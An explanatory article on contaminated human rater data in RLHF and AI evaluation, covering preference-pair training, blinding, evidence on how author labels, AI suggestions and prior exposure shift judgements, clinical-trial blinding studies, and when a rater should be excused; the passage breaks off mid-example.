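# Handling contaminated human rater data in RLHF and AI evaluation

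## What is contaminated rater data?

AI developers pay people, called *raters*, to judge what their systems produce. Each thing a rater judges is an *item*, usually a prompt with one response or with two to compare. Developers use the ratings to train models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to measure how good a model is. In both cases, they make assumptions about what the rater knew at the time. A rating is *contaminated* when information or help that the project's designers meant to keep from the rater has influenced it.

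In this hypothetical case, a company wants to know which of two chatbots answers medical questions better. It writes 400 questions, collects an answer to each from both chatbots, and has three raters compare every pair. The raters don't know which chatbot wrote which answer or what answer the company expects. On her third day, after rating 120 items, one rater realises that she saw some of the questions in an earlier project, where she had a sheet of expected answers. She goes back through her items, finds 25 that she remembers, and tells the project manager the same afternoon. The manager now has to decide what to do about the rater, her ratings and the evaluation.

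### From ratings to a trained model

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) splits the standard RLHF pipeline into three stages. First, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Then a separate model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those preferences. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. The reward model learns from a file of *preference pairs*, each containing two responses and a label showing which one the rater chose.

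The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and takes the probability that a rater prefers A to B to be the logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37$, or about 73%. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same probability. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because only differences matter.

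To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the whole thing to minimise this loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Each choice pushes on the gap between the scores with a force equal to one minus the probability the model had given that choice. So A, the expected choice, widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and B, the surprising one, narrows it with a force of 0.73. At this gap, a rating that goes the wrong way therefore pushes about 2.7 times as hard as one that goes the right way. One such rating does little harm in a large dataset, where plenty of others counteract it, but a few hundred that all lean the same way can do much more.

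A preference pair doesn't record why the rater chose one response over the other. Raters often answer on a five-point or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. The record is the same whether a rater picked A after reading both responses or because it matched an answer sheet she remembered. To find the contaminated pairs later, the developer needs other information, such as a log of who rated what and when.

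Laboratories disclose little about how they do this in practice. Lambert describes data collection as among the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose developers released all of its human preference data along with their collection methods. Some of the best-documented rules against exposure come from human baseline studies, in which people take the same test as a model for comparison. These people answer questions rather than rate responses, but prior knowledge poses the same problem.

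### From ratings to a score

The same side-by-side comparison can be used for evaluation, where ratings determine the result much more directly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks in which experts compare unlabelled work by models and by human professionals. They sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and gave every sample to three raters, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested, matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time.

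Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, uses Bradley–Terry instead. The formula is the same as above, but each score belongs to a model rather than to a single response. Arena's *FAQ* describes how the fitted scores become a public leaderboard. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on it, according to Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

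Bad ratings are easier to correct in an evaluation than in RLHF. If the individual ratings still exist, an evaluator can remove a bad one and recompute the win rate in seconds. Deleting a rating does not undo its effect on a reward model that has already trained on it, or on a language model trained against that reward model.

### Contamination depends on the protocol

A protocol is the set of rules that says who rates which items, and with what information and help. No piece of knowledge contaminates a rating in itself. The sheet of expected answers is the problem in the opening case, but many evaluations give the grader such a sheet as part of the protocol. For example, *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark from the data company Surge AI, gives its automated grader notes written by each task's author, which include the ground truth about the code.

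A rater is *exposed* if she has had information or help that the protocol was meant to withhold, but her rating is contaminated only if the exposure influenced it. The rater in the opening case might well have preferred the same answers on all 25 questions without seeing the sheet. Nobody can directly observe whether exposure influenced a rating, so managers usually know about exposure but have to guess at contamination.

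Benchmark builders take their clearest precautions against people having already seen an item or its answer. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of public health knowledge, drew 600 questions from the 800 that reviewers had checked and divided them among five test takers who had not reviewed them. *VGenST-Bench* (2026), a video-reasoning benchmark, went further and split its 25 participants into three groups, with nobody working on more than one stage. Where separation is impractical, a project can ask participants what they have already seen or know. Participants in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* (2025) marked the questions whose answers they already knew, so that the researchers could exclude those questions. *AVMeme Exam* (2026) asked participants before each question whether they had already seen the meme clip. In a test of cultural knowledge, having seen the clip is arguably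 part of the ability being tested, so it makes sense to record familiarity but not obviously to prevent it.

Raters who have never seen an item can still favour a brand if they know which model wrote each response. *Blinding* means keeping such facts from raters. Arena's leaderboard counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. Visitors can also choose models by name, but Arena keeps those votes for research and leaves them out of the rankings. The same vote on the same pair of responses can therefore be valid or inadmissible, depending on whether the rater could see the models' names.

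Blinding can also fail without anybody breaking a rule. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files they gave to experts but left style and content unchanged, and they concede that the experts may have guessed which model they were judging. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Removing these clues would have meant altering the work being judged. *VGenST-Bench* addressed a related problem in a small study of video quality through its choice of raters. It used three graduate students with no background in computer vision or generative video, who would be less likely to look for the visual flaws that specialists associate with generated footage.

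A rater can also see a colleague's or a model's verdict. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgements on how AI agents handle private information, each rater first submitted labels, a preference and a written explanation. The interface then showed an AI-generated comparison of the two responses, and the rater could revise everything. The initial judgement is independent of the AI, but the comparison may have influenced any revision, so an analyst who wants independent human opinion needs the initial version.

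The design in *sudo L7* is harder to interpret. Two engineers judged coding agents' attempts against lists of criteria. Each gave 293 verdicts, each on one criterion for one attempt, and the second engineer did not see the first's labels. But wherever the candidate model graders were unanimous, Heiner and colleagues showed both engineers the graders' verdict before they confirmed or overturned it. The engineers agreed with each other on 85% of the verdicts, and each model grader agreed with the reference engineer on 85–86%. This is not contamination, because the protocol called for showing the engineers those verdicts. Still, if people tend to go along with a unanimous verdict they are shown, both agreement figures will be higher than they would have been with blinded engineers, which makes them weaker evidence of independent agreement.

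Protocols differ most on raters who hand the work to an AI. *Seek-and-Solve* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, prohibited the people who set its human baseline from using language models or reverse image search. They could make limited text searches to recall a fact, such as where a landmark stands, but not to solve the problem.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) set a much looser rule. Participants could use the internet and AI tools to look for information, but they "must not exclusively rely on AI". The study tested whether people and an AI model together do better than either alone on 1,886 items, which ranged from general knowledge to long documents. In 306 of these items, participants read a conversation or log and rated whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The researchers recruited 424 people through Prolific, a platform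 that supplies paid study participants, from a pool with experience evaluating AI. The interface blocked copying and pasting, and the researchers excluded four people who failed attention checks, which left 420 in the data.

A participant who asks a chatbot for background and then makes up her own mind breaks the rules of *Seek-and-Solve* but not those of Xu and colleagues. Copying the chatbot's answer unread breaks both. The looser rule is much harder to enforce. The attention checks were simple factual questions and instructions to follow, which a participant relying entirely on a chatbot could presumably pass, and having to retype a question discourages chatbot use but doesn't prevent it. The paper calls this condition "unassisted", which is best read as meaning only that the researchers supplied no assistance.

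In another condition of the same study, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. When the model was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Those answers are not contaminated by the definition used here, because Xu and colleagues set out to measure the effect of the suggestions. They would be contaminated if someone reused them as independent human judgements, even though the participants did nothing wrong.

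When a protocol doesn't cover AI tools or earlier projects, the purpose of the ratings is usually the best guide to what its designers intended. A developer who pays for human preferences doesn't want a chatbot's, even if the instructions don't mention chatbots. It is much less clear whether the developer would mind a rater using a search engine to check a date.

### Bad ratings that are not contaminated

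Raters make mistakes for many ordinary reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue, interface design and gradual drift in how raters apply labels among the causes of variation in preference data. Purely random error affects results differently from contamination, as the two responses from earlier show. Careful raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If one rating in ten records the opposite of what the rater meant, A's share falls to 68% and the gap that best fits the data shrinks to 0.78, but A stays ahead unless these random slips affect more than half of all ratings. If one rater in ten instead recognises B's style and always votes for B, A's share falls to 66% and the gap to 0.65. This drop is similar in size, but these votes all favour B. Once about 32% of raters behave like this, B overtakes A even though careful raters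 prefer A, and collecting more ratings from the same pool only makes the wrong result look more certain.

Honest disagreement is different because neither rater has made a mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and much of the remaining disagreement is probably a matter of taste or close calls. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater considers an answer "helpful" if it is informative, while another wants emotional support and a third wants something to act on. Some projects invite such differences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work, in which researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Crowdworkers who disagreed about those terms were still following the protocol. High agreement doesn't show that data is clean, either, because raters who have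 all seen the same answer sheet will also tend to agree.

Sabotage is a matter of intent, so a fully blinded rater can still commit it by deliberately preferring the worse response. The rater in the opening case was exposed to forbidden information but was entirely honest about it. Exposure and sabotage can occur together, for instance when someone with a stake in one chatbot learns which answers are its own, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

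The last confusion is over the word "contamination", which AI researchers most often use to mean that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. The model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. This problem doesn't involve the rater, and even a fully blinded rater would be right to prefer a memorised answer if it was the better one. But a single leak can contaminate both the model and the rater. Patwardhan and colleagues published the prompts and reference files for their 220 tasks, so a future model could train on them and a future rater could read them. Heiner and colleagues, by contrast, keep their real grading criteria private. When a leak affects both, the two problems need separate fixes, which are replacing the exposed rater and retraining the model on clean data.

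### The person, the ratings and the pipeline

In the medical questions example, the manager can *excuse* the rater, which means taking her off some or all of the remaining items. This does not settle what to do with the 120 ratings she has already given. Since her exposure is limited to particular questions, the manager can excuse her from any more that she recognises and let her rate the rest.

How the manager should handle the ratings depends on which ones the exposure could have affected. The manager might keep the 95 ratings on unfamiliar questions and *discard* the 25 on familiar ones, or *repair* the data by asking a new rater to judge those 25 items.

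Whether to *restart* the evaluation, meaning to run it again from a point before the exposure, depends on how much the result could change. Suppose all 1,200 ratings are in, chatbot A won 696 of them (58%), and the exposed rater chose A on 20 of her 25 familiar questions. Without those 25 ratings, A has 676 wins out of 1,175, or 57.5%. If new raters judged the same 25 items and all chose B, A would still have 56.3%. The margin of error is about 5 points, even on the cautious assumption that three ratings of one item carry no more information than a single rating, so A stays ahead. This is a small *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats a calculation under other assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. The conclusion holds here, so the manager has no reason to restart.

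So the rater stays on most items, the manager discards some of her ratings, and the evaluation stands. If the facts were slightly different, some of these decisions would change and others would not. If she had recognised the first familiar question before rating it and said so at once, the manager would have excused her from the familiar questions and had no ratings to discard. If the company had already trained a reward model on the same comparisons, deleting 25 rows from the file would not have changed that model, and someone would have to decide separately whether to retrain it. If every rater on the project had received the old answer sheet, excusing her would achieve nothing, since her replacement would know the answers too. The company would have to discard everyone's ratings on the leaked questions, write new questions and rerun that part of the evaluation, and she could still be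 one of the raters.

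## How much does exposure change a rater's judgement?

The manager in the medical questions example could keep the evaluation because chatbot A stayed ahead even when every replacement rating went to B. That test is only useful when few ratings come from exposed raters. If exposed raters had supplied a third of the ratings, the same worst-case assumption would put A behind if its win rate were below 75%. The manager would then need a realistic estimate of how much exposure changes a rating.

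Researchers have tested the effects of author labels and AI suggestions by showing them to some people, withholding them from others, and comparing the two groups' answers. There is less evidence on raters who have seen the material before. The largest body of evidence on raters who know which group each result belongs to comes from clinical trials, and it is also the most contradictory.

### Knowing who wrote a response

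In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how labels affect judgements of literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of these retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write an alternative version of each. Participants read a description of a style, such as Cockney or science fiction, and chose the version that matched it better.

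The researchers recruited 580 people through Prolific and dropped 24 who ran out of time or failed attention checks. The remaining 556 judged five pairs of texts each. One randomly chosen group of 186 saw the texts marked only "A" and "B". Another 185 saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The last 185 saw the same labels swapped.

| Labels | Share of choices that went to GPT-4's version | 95% confidence interval |
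|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 52.1–58.5% |
| True | 47.8% | 44.6–51.0% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% |

Haverals and Martin's headline figure is the 13.7-point difference between true and swapped labels. That is a Cohen's h of 0.28, on a standard measure of the distance between two proportions where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. A leak in a blinded project reveals the real names rather than swapped ones, so the relevant comparison is between no labels and true labels, a difference of 7.5 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, GPT-4's lead of 0.21 becomes a deficit of 0.09.

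A 7.5-point shift can matter a great deal in AI evaluation. In the GDPval comparison, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 was only 2.4 points short of an even split with human professionals. The shift is still much smaller than the worst case. If a third of a project's raters learned the true names and shifted by 7.5 points, the overall win rate would move by 2.5 points.

So most exposed ratings probably come out as they would have done anyway. The average does hide some changes, because ratings that move in opposite directions cancel out. We can't count these in Haverals and Martin's human data, since each person saw a given pair only once, but we can estimate them from their second study, in which 14 language models judged the same pairs under both true and swapped labels. The models chose the AI-written text 25.8 percentage points more often when it was labelled as human, but changed their verdict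 on 32.5% of pairs. Those figures imply that about 29% of verdicts moved towards the text labelled as human and about 3% moved away from it.

When 13 models did the same task as the human participants, every model showed a larger labelling effect than the human average. The models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time under true labels and 64.1% under swapped ones. They date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current graders may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to assume that replacing an exposed person with a model solves the problem.

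The models gave reasons for their choices, and the reasons changed along with the labels. When a model discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favour the other text in 30.1% of cases. A plausible explanation from an automated grader is therefore weak evidence that a label did not influence it. It is an open question whether the same is true of people, because Haverals and Martin asked their human participants only for a choice.

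Participants without labels took 116 seconds per pair on average, compared with about 90 seconds for those with labels. The medians were closer, at 78 seconds against 65–68. Perhaps people use labels as a shortcut and read less closely before they decide.

Among ordinary AI ratings, the 7.5-point figure applies most closely to comparisons of AI output with human work, as in GDPval. Even there, some of the effect may be respect for Queneau rather than a preference for human writing, because the experiment's labels set a celebrated author against a chatbot. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar effect, but only in models. It is therefore still unclear how much of the effect in humans comes from Queneau's reputation.

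Evidence from comparisons between a human and an AI applies less directly to comparisons between two chatbots, where a rater can't favour the human but may favour the brand she uses at home. Different raters have different favourites, so their biases could partly cancel out, and the average shift might be small even if many individual ratings changed. But if all the raters have just read that one company's new model is the best in the world, they could easily lean the same way. In either case, Arena's exclusion of votes cast with the models' names showing is sensible.

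A label can also influence judgement more when the task has no right answer, as with style, which is largely a matter of taste. One of the 30 exercises was a lipogram, a text that must avoid a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. People chose it 12 times out of 31 when the labels were true and 6 times out of 33 when it was labelled as human-written, the opposite of the general pattern. With so few people, the reversal could easily be chance, but there is no sign that a human label helped a text with a fault anyone could check.

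### Seeing a model's verdict

A rater who has seen a model's verdict can adopt it instead of forming her own view of the response, which she would still have to do if she knew only who the author was. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how often this happens in subjective labelling tasks, where more than one answer is defensible. In their preregistered experiment, 350 crowdworkers produced 7,000 labels across four conditions, with two datasets and two language models. Some saw labels suggested by a model, and a baseline group worked without them.

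People followed the suggestions enough to change the overall distribution of labels by a statistically significant amount. They did not work faster, but they reported more confidence in their work. If a project manager asks an exposed rater whether she is sure of her judgement, she may therefore be surer because of the exposure.

Participants in Xu and colleagues' study adopted wrong suggestions 61% of the time, which gives some idea of how large the effect of exposure can be. Some participants would have made the same mistake alone, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit on how often a wrong suggestion changed an answer.

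Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels to score language models, and the models' measured performance rose significantly. This increase is circular, because scoring a model against human labels is meant to measure how often it gives the answer that people give independently. If the people have seen the model's answer and gone along with it, part of the score measures the model's agreement with itself.

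Suppose that model X labels 100 posts as hostile or not hostile, and that independent raters would agree with 68 of its labels. Now show the raters X's labels first, and suppose they give way on half of the 32 posts where they would have disagreed. X's measured accuracy rises to 84%, although its output is exactly the same as before. In general, if $a$ is the rate of independent agreement and $s$ is the share of disagreements in which raters give way, then

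$$\text{measured accuracy} = a + (1 - a)s$$

As $s$ approaches 1, every model scores 100%, however bad it is.

Using the same labels to compare models does more damage. A rival model, Y, might match independent raters on 75 of the 100 posts, which would make it better than X. Sixteen posts now have X's label instead of the raters' own. If Y does as well on those posts as it does elsewhere, it matched the original human label on 12 of them and missed it on 4. Against the new labels, it is wrong on the 12 and right on the 4, so its score drops to 67%, 17 points below X's, even though Y is the better model.

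The same problem affects training, where it is harder to see. A reward model trained on assisted ratings learns partly from the model that made the suggestions, even though every row in the data file is labelled as a human preference.

This is probably the easiest exposure experiment to apply to AI rating, because the participants did much the same work as raters. But the researchers chose which crowdworkers saw suggestions, whereas a rater who secretly consults a chatbot chooses when to ask. She is likely to ask about the items she finds hardest, where she has the least reason to resist the answer. She may well adopt the chatbot's answers on those items more often than the participants adopted suggestions, while her ratings on easy items might be good.

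The answer sheet in the medical example works in a similar way, but it has more authority. Most people know that a model's suggestion might be wrong, whereas a sheet headed "expected answers" is presented as correct. On questions where the rater clearly remembers the sheet, it probably influences her at least as much as a chatbot's suggestion would. A manager therefore has reason to treat the 25 remembered questions more seriously than if the rater had only guessed which chatbot wrote each answer.

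### Having met the material before

A rater may also have seen an item before without learning any expected answer. Haverals and Martin collected some incidental evidence on this when they asked their participants about *Exercises in Style*. 382 did not know the book, 128 had heard of it and 46 had read it.

The researchers needed to ask participants whether they knew the book because familiarity could have produced a false labelling effect. Someone who knew the book might recognise Queneau's version and prefer it regardless of the label. By chance, 18 of the book's readers were in the group with true labels and only 7 in the group with swapped labels. Having fewer people who favoured Queneau's version in the swapped group would raise GPT-4's share there, as a labelling effect would. But the effect remained when people who knew the book were excluded. The difference between true and swapped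 labels was 13.7 points with everyone included, 14.0 without the 46 people who had read the book, and 13.4 with only those who did not know it at all.

This settles whether familiarity explains the labelling effect, but the same figures suggest that familiarity might change judgements in its own right. Among people who saw no labels, those who did not know the book chose GPT-4's version 57.7% of the time. The published averages imply about 53% for those who had heard of the book and about 44% for those who had read it. The gap of roughly 14 points between those who had read the book and those who did not know it is as large as the labelling effect.

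The 44% figure comes from 21 readers making about 105 choices, so its margin of error is at least 10 points either way. The study also didn't randomly assign people to read Queneau. People who choose experimental French fiction may simply like his style, and might have preferred his versions at first sight. Still, it would be a mistake to cite this study as evidence that prior familiarity is harmless.

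Psychologists have studied a related problem, people taking part in the same experiment more than once, with conflicting results. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler and colleagues (2015) had people repeat a set of 12 tasks a few days to a month later. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people who had switched to a different experimental condition. In *Participant Nonnaiveté and the Reproducibility of Cognitive Psychology*, Zwaan and colleagues (2018) repeated nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language, and found little difference between newcomers and returning participants.

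The type of task could explain the disagreement. If an experiment depends on how a question is worded, a person who remembers the other wording can see what the researchers are varying, or can repeat her earlier answer. A person who knows the purpose of a reaction-time test has much less control over her result. Rating a chatbot's answer is more like the wording experiment, since the rater can give any opinion she likes.

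Even so, a smaller difference between two experimental conditions doesn't show whether a particular rating is biased, or in which direction, which is what an AI developer needs to know. For AI ratings, the more obvious danger is that a returning rater remembers her previous verdict and repeats it. Showing her the same item twice to check her consistency would then partly test her memory. If she saw the item with no answer attached and no longer remembers what she thought of it, there is little reason to expect a consistent bias towards either response.

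### Clinical assessors who know the treatment

Doctors have worried about unblinded judges for much longer than AI developers have. In many clinical trials, an assessor decides whether a patient has improved. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment is in much the same position as a rater who knows which model wrote each response.

Researchers usually report the effect as a *ratio of odds ratios* (ROR). An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome in treated and untreated patients, so a value below 1 means that the treatment appears to help. The ROR then compares unblinded with blinded assessment:

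$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{odds ratio with unblinded assessors}}{\text{odds ratio with blinded assessors}}$$

An ROR below 1 means the treatment looks better when assessors know who received it. Suppose 40% of untreated patients relapse, and blinded assessors record a relapse in 35% of treated patients. With an ROR of 0.64, unblinded assessors would record a relapse in about 26% of treated patients. The apparent benefit would grow from 5 percentage points to 14.

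*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reported an ROR of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. It also found exaggerated benefits for subjective outcomes measured on a scale and for the time until a subjective event occurred. However, when it combined four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, the ROR was 1.01, or practically no effect. Knowing the treatment may distort judgement, and the pooled figure may hide this because it includes outcomes that leave no room for opinion.

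The largest later study does not fit that explanation. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, part of the MetaBLIND project, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) examined 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. Their analysis of assessor blinding used only subjective outcomes, from 397 trials, and found an ROR of 1.01, a separate result that happens to match the pooled figure in Page and colleagues' review. The effect did not grow as outcomes became more subjective. The ROR was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgement, 1.05 for those that needed a moderate amount and 1.10 for those that needed the most, all with wide margins of error.

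Much of the conflict seems to come from how the studies compare assessors. Some compare blinded and unblinded assessors within a single trial, so that both judge the same outcome in the same patients. MetaBLIND instead compared trials that used blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies and reported the two designs separately.

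| Review | Comparison | Outcomes | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues | Within trials | Subjective, yes or no | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials | Yes or no | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | Yes or no | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
| Page and colleagues | Between trials | Objective and subjective | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials | Subjective | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

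The within-trial figures are more informative for AI rating because they come closest to measuring what a judge would have said without the extra knowledge. Trials that blind their assessors tend to differ from other trials in many other ways. In MetaBLIND, for example, they were also more likely to have properly hidden the next patient's group from the staff enrolling patients.

Errors in classification are a more plausible explanation for MetaBLIND's null result than differences in trial quality. Moustgaard and colleagues often had to infer from phrases such as "double blind" whether an assessor knew the treatment. They had planned to repeat the analysis using only trials that reported this explicitly, but there were too few. If some trials ended up in the wrong group, the two groups would look more alike and the ROR would move towards 1. Differences in trial quality should instead make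 the effect of blinding look larger than it is because, as Moustgaard and colleagues point out, better methods usually go together. The interval is also wide enough to include a 14% exaggeration, the same as Pitre and colleagues' within-trial estimate.

There isn't much within-trial evidence. Pitre and colleagues' estimate covers 83 trials, and they rated their certainty in it as moderate. Other figures in this literature can give a false impression of independent support. For example, Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, quote exaggerations of between 27% and 68%, but those come from the same three reviews that Page and colleagues used for subjective outcomes. A modest average effect with large variation between settings seems more likely than either no effect or a consistently large one.

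The direction of the effect can also vary. Page and colleagues' review includes a group of trials that compared oral and intravenous versions of the same drug for a viral eye infection. The unblinded assessors' results were less favourable to the new oral version, although the margin of error just includes no difference. Perhaps they expected the intravenous drug to work better. An AI rater who learns the models' names might likewise favour an established model over a new one, so a developer can't assume that a leak helped its latest release.

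Evidence on harms, which is relevant to safety ratings, again suggests a bias. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared trials within meta-analyses of drug side effects. Where participants knew their treatment, the odds ratios for harm were about a third lower than in blinded trials (ROR 0.68). The parallel with rating AI answers is less direct, because patients who know what they are taking may report their own symptoms differently, and raters have no symptoms to report. But a rater could be more forgiving of a risky answer from a model she trusts.

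The clinical ratios can be roughly translated into AI terms. Suppose that raters mark each response as pass or fail, and that two chatbots would each pass half the time under blinding. If the raters learn the names and favour chatbot A, an ROR of 0.86 on the odds of failing would raise A's pass rate to about 54%, and an ROR of 0.64 would raise it to 61%. The 7.5-point shift from author labels lies between these increases of about 4 and 11 points, which is mildly reassuring given how different the settings are.

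Where a group of raters falls in that range depends partly on their stake in the result. A doctor who has treated a patient for months wants the treatment to have worked. A freelancer paid by the hour to compare anonymous chatbots mostly doesn't care which wins, so clinical figures may overstate her bias. An employee rating a model she helped build is more like the doctor. Clinical researchers often fail to separate caring for patients from assessing them. Kahan and colleagues found that, among trials where some of the people involved knew the treatment, the assessor was blinded in 15 of 21 with an independent assessor, but in only 6 of 25 where a doctor or carer did the assessing.

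Raters who only check facts or calculations are plausibly immune to these effects. The lipogram result also suggests this, but the clinical evidence can't confirm it. For objective outcomes, MetaBLIND's ROR was 0.94, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.26, which is compatible both with no effect and with effects as large as those Page and colleagues reported for subjective judgements.

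## When should a rater be excused?

Companies hire some raters for their prior knowledge. A doctor notices the wrong dose in a chatbot's answer because she already knows the right one, so a rule against prior knowledge would remove the best raters first. But the rater in the medical questions example also had prior knowledge, and her manager had good reason to take her off the questions she remembered.

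The manager should excuse a rater from an item if the rater knows something specific to that item that could plausibly change the rating and that the intended judge, meaning the kind of person whose opinion the project wants, wouldn't know. A doctor's training isn't a reason to excuse her, because it concerns the field in general, whereas an answer sheet concerns the item itself.

### Knowing the field but not the item

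*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, has an unusually careful protocol for dealing with what participants could know beforehand. It compared the models with 24 researchers who had experience directly related to the tasks. At least two researchers attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The researchers were test takers rather than raters, but raters present the same problem.

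Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. During that time, Jaffe and Sherburn gave them only a high-level summary of the problem. The experts then received the full instructions and some of the data, and had up to 40 hours of computing time on one AI chip to get the best score they could. The final score came from a separate test set they never saw.

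The experts did not write any code. They described each experiment to an AI model called the Coder, which ran it and reported back. The Coder needed the test set to score the work, so it could have leaked information about it. Jaffe and Sherburn told it never to reveal anything about the test set, removed the test scores from its reports, and had another model check each report before the expert read it. They also didn't tell the Coder whether it was working for a person or a model, so it had no basis for treating the two differently.

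The preparation made the human baseline stronger. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15–4.37). If the experts hadn't prepared, a critic could have attributed some of that lead to their having forgotten relevant material. The written reviews might also be useful later, as a partial record of what each expert had read, if it emerged that one of them had already seen a solution.

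The summary is the weakest part of the arrangement, because one detailed enough to guide 16 hours of reading may let a good expert guess the task. Jaffe and Sherburn limited the damage by writing tasks that had no published solution and that nobody could do well by copying the solution to a similar problem. They also keep the tasks private, so an expert who guesses the topic and reads everything about it still has to work out a solution.

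They prohibited AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. As worded, this rule doesn't stop an expert from using AI to find papers for the literature review. That seems reasonable, since finding papers only adds to her knowledge of the field.

A rating project could copy most of this. Raters could study medical guidelines and practise on spare questions for as long as they liked, provided none of those questions appeared in the evaluation.

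### Who is the intended judge?

Even practice on the item itself can be acceptable, depending on whose performance or opinion the project wants. GameWorld, a benchmark of 170 video-game tasks, reports results for two graduate students in computer science. One had never seen the games, while the other had studied the rules and practised the controls. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI agents in interactive worlds, uses the first student's results because it needs a reference for first-time play. The second student would have been the right choice for a comparison with skilled players. Because GameWorld reports the two students separately, other researchers can use the results they need without excusing either student.

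*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had to be much stricter. The benchmark has 135 puzzle games without instructions, and it scores a model by how many actions the model needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. Anyone who has played a game once knows its rules, so they can no longer serve as a comparison.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, released three of the games in July 2025, and more than 1,200 people played them on its website over the next month. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the records showed each player's first run after logging in, but some people might already have played anonymously. ARC Prize therefore excluded all these results from its standardised scoring, which it based on a controlled study instead.

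In that study, members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game. The staff never mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

The single-attempt rule prevented repeat play at the centre, but it could not rule out earlier play at home. ARC Prize's description of the study doesn't mention asking participants about this. The three preview games are among those with published human results, and anyone who attempted them at the centre after July 2025 could have played them online first. The risk is probably small, because few people in San Francisco would have come across the preview. It hardly arises for the 110 games that ARC Prize keeps private, so participants don't need to be screened for earlier play of those games.

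### Could it move the rating?

Some knowledge about an item is harmless. Knowing that a colleague wrote the prompt, or having seen it in a training manual without an answer, doesn't tell a rater which response is better. The experiments on exposure suggest excusing raters most readily when they remember an answer or know other people's verdicts, and somewhat less readily when they know the models' names. If a rater only has to check a calculation, what she knows about its author probably matters little.

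The word "could" sets a deliberately low bar. The manager is deciding about ratings that don't exist yet, so nobody can prove that the knowledge has influenced them. Giving a few items to somebody else also usually takes little effort. Discarding ratings already given is a separate decision, and it should require more evidence because it destroys data.

### Five raters

A physician who grades medical answers should not normally be excused. The project hired her for her general medical knowledge, which ought to affect her ratings. She should be excused from a question based on one of her own patients, because she would know how the case turned out and other doctors wouldn't. She might also be the wrong person to judge whether patients can follow an explanation, since she may no longer notice which words would confuse them. In that case the project has hired the wrong kind of rater, but her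 ratings are not contaminated.

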